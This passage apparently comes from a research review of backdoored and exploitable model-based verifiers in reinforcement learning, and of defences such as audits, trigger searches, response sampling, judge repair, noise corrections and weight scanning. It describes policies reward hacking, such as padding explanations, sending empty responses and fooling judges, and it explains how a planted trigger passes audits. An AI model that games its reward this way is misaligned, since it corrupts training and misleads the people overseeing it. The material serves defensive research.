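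| HERO with bands of ±0.05 | +2.65 | −0.39 | −2.6 |
| VeriGate | +2.65 | −0.58 | −2.65 |
| Both must accept | 0 | −0.58 | −2.65 |

With HERO or VeriGate, the trigger helps a wrong answer only on questions where all of the policy's answers are wrong. The policy would probably learn to solve the questions it can and write guesses containing the trigger for the rest. It could also start using the trigger on easier questions, where the rule would penalise wrong answers but not the trigger itself. A laboratory could remove this incentive by discarding every group in which the rule rejects all the answers, as DAPO does, but VeriGate would then never use its model.

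### Showing the model less text

Like General-Verifier, TinyV doesn't receive the reasoning as input. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is an advantage for security because a phrase in the reasoning can't act as a trigger.

Showing the model only the boxed answer is especially useful when both the rule and the model must accept. The trigger then has to be inside the box, where it may also cause the rule to reject the answer. A strict rule would reject "π/4, as required" even though π/4 is correct, so the policy would lose reward by adding the phrase, and training would discourage it. If the model read the whole response, the policy could put the phrase outside the box, where the rule would ignore it.

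A trigger can still fit inside a boxed answer. Huang and colleagues' junk answers had no reasoning around them, yet one small maths model accepted the empty explanations 77.9 per cent of the time.

A planted trigger can be a formatting feature instead of a word. Xu and colleagues sorted the harmless differences that cause errors in rule-based verifiers into 31 types, including redundant parentheses, semicolons in place of commas, and alternative commands for printing the same fraction. An attacker could train a model-based verifier to accept any answer with one of these features. Policies already produce them sometimes, and a person reading the answers would probably not find them suspicious.

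A laboratory could remove many such features by having a program parse each answer and rewrite it in a standard form before passing it to the model. However, a program that can parse an answer can often grade it too, so rewriting would help least with the answers that most need a model. Withholding the question from the model would block triggers placed in it, but the model sometimes needs the question to judge whether two answers are equivalent. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these restrictions against a planted trigger.

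### Answers that no rule can grade

One HardVerify-Math question asks which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference answer is a full sentence saying the stopped clock does. When a policy answered "stopped", Prime Verifier rejected the answer even though it was correct.

If a rule rejects almost every answer to a question, right or wrong, most of these designs rely on the model. TinyV's verdict becomes the reward. HERO puts all the responses in the rejected band, where the reward model ranks them. VeriGate treats them all as failures and falls back on the process model. Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer would block the trigger, but it would also reject the correct answers, so the policy would learn nothing from the question.

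On many free-form questions, a policy could still learn something from a rule alone. Math-verify, for example, accepted nearly half of the correct answers to Ma and colleagues' science and finance questions. But the policy may also learn the wrong things. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on hard-to-check questions using only a rule, its score on the easily checked benchmarks fell slightly, from 48.2 to 47.4.

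A partial rule can help where a complete one is impossible. Another HardVerify-Math question asks for the rents of two types of room, and the reference answer is a sentence giving 240 yuan for type A and 210 yuan for type B. A program could reject any response that doesn't contain both numbers before consulting the model. The policy could then no longer earn a reward with the trigger and no answer, but it could still earn one by swapping the two rents and adding the trigger. The agent that Froger and colleagues trained found its exploit where there was little for such exact checks to test.

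A laboratory could instead require a second model, from a different publisher, to accept the answer too. Tao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted 6.3 per cent of wrong answers to hard-to-check maths questions. If it were the second model and had no backdoor, the pair would accept about 6 per cent of wrong answers with the trigger, instead of 95 per cent. If each model independently accepted 86 per cent of correct answers, both would accept 74 per cent of them. Where a rule is also available, the laboratory could accept an answer if either the rule or both models accepted it, which would raise the share of correct answers accepted to 96 per cent.

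That calculation is optimistic, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together were worth only about two independent votes. Verifiers built from the same starting weights could also share a backdoor. Few studies have tested combined judges in reinforcement learning, and apparently none has tested them against a planted trigger.

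Training only on questions that a rule can grade may be simpler, but the evidence on whether it lowers scores is mixed. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Prime Verifier on two sets of questions. The model scored 53.0 on HardVerify-Math after training on questions with easily checked answers, and 58.6 after training on questions with harder-to-check answers. Tao and colleagues found the opposite. With a rule alone, training on easily checked questions gave 57.1 on the hard-to-check benchmarks, while training on hard-to-check questions gave 54.2. Training with HERO on the hard-to-check questions gave 56.5, still below 57.1. The question sets in each study may have differed in other ways, and both studies used only questions with fairly short answers.

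Another option is to drop the separate verifier and reward the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. This leaves no downloaded verifier in which to hide a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe one such method, RLPR, which distinguished correct from incorrect answers to general questions better than either a rule or a model-based verifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RLPR scored about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the rule and 0.69 for the model. Like rules, such rewards still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

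## Finding a planted trigger before and during training

A laboratory that uses a model-based verifier can look for a trigger by testing the verifier before training or by checking the policy's responses during training. Testing beforehand takes fewer resources, but it finds only the weaknesses that the test cases cover.

### Tests built from known mistakes

Ray wrote pairs of checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and short programs. In each pair, one checker had deliberate bugs and the other was strict. A fuzzer then generated answers in fixed categories, such as contradictory answers or printed text in place of a returned value, and logged every case that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected.

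Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none. The logs also showed that requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false-positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent, and that a tighter numeric tolerance removed the remaining false positives.

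Ray points out that an error rate of zero applies only to the generated cases, and that it can also mean the checker never evaluated them. For example, the open-source library jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of cases that a checker could parse, next to the error rate.

A search through a fixed pool of answer templates fooled the buggy arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. But the pool contained templates that matched the checker's bugs. If a checker's only fault were accepting "as required", the same search would miss it unless somebody had thought to include that phrase in the pool. Ray also tested only programs, where a reader of the code could have found the bugs anyway.

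### Predicting how training will fail

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from an audit of the verifier the kind of failure that training would produce. In their task, a model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can calculate exactly which features decided the outcome. The true reward is highest when the explanation cites those features and no others.

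They built seven kinds of faulty verifier and scored prepared explanations with each one. Their main measure was selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They also noted whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731.

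| Verifier | Selection error | Direction | True reward after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838 and 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Ignores the reasons given | 0.504 | Optimistic | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.208 | Optimistic | 0.667 and 0.639 | The model padded its explanations |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | Pessimistic | 0.678 and 0.648 | Noise weakened the signal |
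| Language-model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

A separate audit on the training cases measured the judge's selection error. The audit suggested that the judge would be harmless, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit it. This result comes from only one run.

In these runs, the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that gave any learning signal, which a short pilot run can estimate. The loss was 2.3 times steeper for optimistic verifiers than for pessimistic ones. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, optimistic verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error, but the size of the loss didn't replicate. The padding reward reduced true reward by about 0.22 in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in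 the ten repeat runs.

A backdoored verifier would pass this audit. Suppose each test pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and the verifier's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing the phrase "as required". If no test answer contains the phrase, the verifier scores the correct answer higher every time and its selection error is zero, the same as for the exact verifier. If 1 per cent of the wrong answers contain it, those pairs are ties and the selection error is still only 0.005. Once the policy has learned to add the phrase to every wrong answer, the selection error rises to 0.5.

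Even when a weakness wasn't planted, a good test result doesn't guarantee a safe training run. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used an automated search to collect thousands of short, natural-looking strings that some judge models wrongly accept in place of an answer. On each of four datasets, fewer than 4 per cent of questions had any string that fooled General-Verifier. Yet when Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the reward, all five training runs collapsed, with about half of the 8,000 responses in each run wrongly rewarded. The policy's responses broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it. Huang and colleagues had trained a much stronger policy against General-Verifier without this problem, so the failure depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

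### Searching for a secret phrase

The difficulty of finding a planted phrase by brute force depends heavily on its length. The 10,000 most common words make 100 million two-word phrases. A laboratory could test each phrase by adding it to a wrong answer that the verifier normally rejects. At 1,000 graded responses per second, this would take about 28 hours and would find a trigger such as "as required". The same search for three-word phrases would take about 32 years. Neither search would find triggers that consist of a formatting habit, a topic or a combination of features.

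The laboratory can improve its search by limiting it to phrases that the policy actually writes, because the attacker needs a trigger that the policy will write. This does not hold if the attacker also supplies the training questions and puts the trigger in them.

If the laboratory samples 5,000 responses of 500 words each, they will contain at most 2.5 million three-word phrases. Testing each phrase in a wrong answer would take about 42 minutes at the same speed. This search can't find a trigger that is absent from the sample, but sampling takes much less compute than training, so the laboratory could collect far more than 5,000 responses. Testing the phrases is better than only checking how the verifier graded the sample, because the trigger may have appeared only in correct responses, which the verifier should accept anyway.

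### How many responses to check

During training, the laboratory can regularly check a random sample of the policy's responses with people or a trusted checker. If a share f of responses are wrong answers with the trigger, the chance that n random responses include none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the laboratory needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1 per cent of responses contain the trigger, n is 299. Since n is close to 3/f, it rises to 2,995 when 0.1 per cent of responses contain the trigger and to 29,956 when 0.01 per cent do.

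The laboratory needs far fewer responses if it chooses which ones to sample. Suppose the verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, of which 390 are correct and ten are wrong answers containing the trigger. A rule that accepts 86 per cent of correct answers and no wrong ones would reject about 55 of the correct answers and all ten wrong ones.

| Where the laboratory samples | Share that are wrong answers with the trigger | Responses to check |
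|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1% | 299 |
| Responses that the verifier accepts | 2.5% | 119 |
| Responses that the verifier accepts and the rule rejects | About 15% | 18 |

The last row is the best case, because it needs a sound rule that recognises most correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that offers some support for looking at disagreements, since most of the responses on which its verifiers disagreed were incorrect. However, disagreement can't reveal a weakness or backdoor that both models share.

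An audit designed to catch triggers at 1 per cent of responses could come too late. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the lowest starting level that led to exploitation was equivalent to a reliable trigger in about 0.75 per cent of responses. A target of 0.1 per cent would be safer. Repeated checks help because their samples add up. Five checks of 299 responses each give about a 95 per cent chance of catching a trigger that stays at 0.2 per cent.

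These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrong response. If it misses one in ten, the 299 becomes 332. A model used as the trusted checker may also have weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that was trained against reasoning judges and learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers used as ground truth.

### From a wrong verdict to a trigger

A reviewer can catch a wrongly accepted answer without recognising a backdoor. A verifier that ordinarily accepts a third of wrong answers makes many such errors, so a reviewer who sees one ending in "as required" has no particular reason to blame the phrase.

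One clue to a planted trigger would be a phrase that becomes more common in rewarded responses to unrelated questions. A policy may pick up "torque" from physics problems, but there is no obvious reason for "as required" to spread through geometry, chemistry and finance at once. Harmless habits also spread this way, and Moya and colleagues proved that they can't be distinguished from triggers using the verdicts alone.

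To test whether a suspect phrase makes the verifier accept wrong answers, the laboratory can take 100 answers that it knows to be wrong and grade each one with and without the phrase. If the verifier accepts 34 without the phrase and 95 with it, the phrase is causing the extra acceptances, whether or not somebody planted it. A harmless phrase would leave the number about the same. The test takes so little compute that the laboratory could run it on the few hundred fastest-growing phrases at every checkpoint.

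Counting phrases would miss some exploits. In Li and colleagues' runs, 88 per cent of the false positives from an unrepaired judge were empty responses, which contain no phrases to count. Response length would have been the better signal there. A trigger that depends on layout would need a separate measure.

Automated detectors are still unreliable at recognising exploits that nobody has described to them. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a language model looked for reward hacking in synthetic coding tasks. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it compared ten attempts at a time instead of judging each alone. For hacks that involved the meaning of the code, it scored between 0 and 0.4. The auditing agent that flagged all of Wang and colleagues' hacked runs did better, but it was tested on only six runs.

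A good score on a separate benchmark can also be misleading. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules not used in training. The model that had learned to pad its explanations still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest overall score because citing everything happened to work well on those rules. Its low precision was the only sign of a problem.

### Repairing a judge

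If a laboratory finds a weakness, it can fine-tune the verifier on examples of it labelled as wrong. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, a general chat model, using the strings their search had found. They then used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against the original judge and the repaired one. They did ten runs for each judge and dataset, and each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses.

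| Dataset | Judge | Mean false positives per run | Median | Runs with 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 655 | 168 | 5 of 10 |
| MATH | Repaired | 42 | 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K | Original | 665 | 86 | 3 of 10 |
| GSM8K | Repaired | 27 | 17 | 0 of 10 |

A few disastrous runs, including one with 5,629 false positives, inflate the original judge's means, so the medians better represent a typical run. The repair clearly worked on both measures. It also stopped the policy from earning rewards with empty responses, which the search hadn't targeted. Like the tiny policy, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the original judge hacked the reward, collecting between 96 and 191 false positives in each of three runs.

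The repair was incomplete. Li and colleagues used two other models to find 3,954 new strings, then tried them on four repaired versions of three judges. At least one string worked on 8.75 to 31 per cent of questions, depending on the version; for the repaired Qwen3-30B, the figure was 10.25 per cent. When they searched for new strings using two of the repaired judges, none of the candidates worked, so an attacker or a policy would have to get the strings from somewhere else.

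The repair generalised better when the training examples were more varied. Li and colleagues sorted the strings for one judge, Omni-Judge, into nine kinds. Training on ten strings that covered all nine kinds left 4 per cent of questions vulnerable to strings from other model families. Training on the ten individually strongest strings left 98 per cent vulnerable, compared with 30 per cent without any repair. A planted phrase would probably belong to none of the nine kinds, so there is little reason to expect this type of repair to remove it.

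Cleaning the text before it reaches the judge has similar limits. Removing strings that contained special formatting or words such as "answer" reduced Omni-Judge's vulnerability from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent. The unrepaired Qwen3-30B's vulnerability fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent, because it was also vulnerable to ordinary words. A filter can't block a trigger made of ordinary words unless the defender knows which words to block.

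Most of these tests used a string as the entire response, which is a worst case. A planted phrase would more likely follow a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues added their strings to the end of wrong answers, at least one string worked on 58 per cent of questions for Omni-Judge, 27.5 per cent for a small Llama model, 23 per cent or fewer for judges based on Qwen and Gemma, and none for Master-RM and the Tencent verifier. This suggests that those two verifiers have little natural weakness to strings in this position, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which an attacker would train to work there.

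### Why corrections for noise don't help

Another approach leaves the verifier alone and adjusts the rewards to allow for its known error rates. Cai and colleagues propose two such methods. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate. With the language-model verifier's rates on MATH-500 (33.6 and 16.2 per cent), an accepted answer is worth about 1.32 and a rejected one about −0.67. A wrong answer has a 33.6 per cent chance of the first value and a 66.4 per cent chance of the second, which average out to zero, as they should.

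The averaging works only if every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. A backdoored verifier always accepts a wrong answer that contains the trigger, so that answer gets a reward of 1.32, the same as an accepted correct answer. If the verifier is accurate apart from the backdoor and the trigger is still rare, both error rates are close to zero and the correction hardly changes the rewards. Any formula that uses only the verdict and the two average error rates will give the triggered answer the same reward as an accepted correct one.

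GRPO's usual calculation of advantages would cancel the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values directly into the update instead.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It weights each response the verifier accepts by ρ₁ and each one it rejects by ρ₁ − 1. To estimate ρ₁, they use a rule as the verifier and send a random sample of its rejections to a small model such as TinyV. This happens to limit what a backdoor in the small model could do, because the model's verdicts affect only the estimate. Suppose a rule accepts 430 of 500 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ten of the 500 wrong answers contain a trigger. With a sound model, the estimate of ρ₁ would be 0.14. A backdoored model would classify the ten triggered answers as correct, raising the estimate to about 0.16. The weight on a triggered answer would change only from −0.86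 to −0.84, so training would still discourage it.

This protection comes from letting the rule decide each case, not from the correction itself. Cai and colleagues found that the corrections still helped when the noise depended on the response, but Gupta and Joshi describe that noise as correct answers rejected because of their format. They add that nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can exploit. They found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors in reinforcement learning.

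### Scanning the weights

Some methods look for a backdoor in the model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a backdoored model to name its own trigger. The model proposes a phrase, the training system adds it to a set of prompts, and the reward depends on how often the phrase sets off the bad behaviour. The tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and covered five backdoors, including one that made a model write insecure code and one that made it produce gibberish.

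Before this training, the models' guesses barely overlapped with the real triggers. Afterwards, the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses ranged from 0.54 to 1, where 1 is an exact match. Further fine-tuning with the recovered phrases cut the backdoors' success rates, which had ranged from 54 to 100 per cent, to about 5 per cent or less. A simpler detector, which looks for words that make a text less fluent, did no better than chance at spotting prompts with a trigger. It would be a poor defence against an ordinary phrase such as "as required".

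None of the five models was a verifier, but a verifier would be easier to scan in one way. The method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it, and a backdoor in a verifier would obviously make it accept wrong answers. The laboratory can measure how well a candidate phrase works by adding it to answers it knows are wrong, without another model to judge the result.

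The method would also be hard to use on verifiers for other reasons. It begins by fine-tuning the model on its original training examples with questions and answers reversed, and the later training failed without this step. A laboratory that downloads a verifier usually doesn't have the poisoned examples. A discriminative verifier such as xVerify, fine-tuned to output only "correct" or "incorrect", may also be unable to describe a trigger in words.

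Natural exploits could also mislead the search. With the insecure-code backdoor, the model often proposed phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code, which slowed training. A verifier that accepts "{" or "Thought process:" would similarly reward the model for guessing those strings. A lab might have to fix these natural weaknesses before a scan could find the planted one.

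Gupta and Joshi list ten families of methods for dealing with verifier errors, from noise corrections to combining several judges, but they don't list scanning a verifier's weights for a planted trigger.
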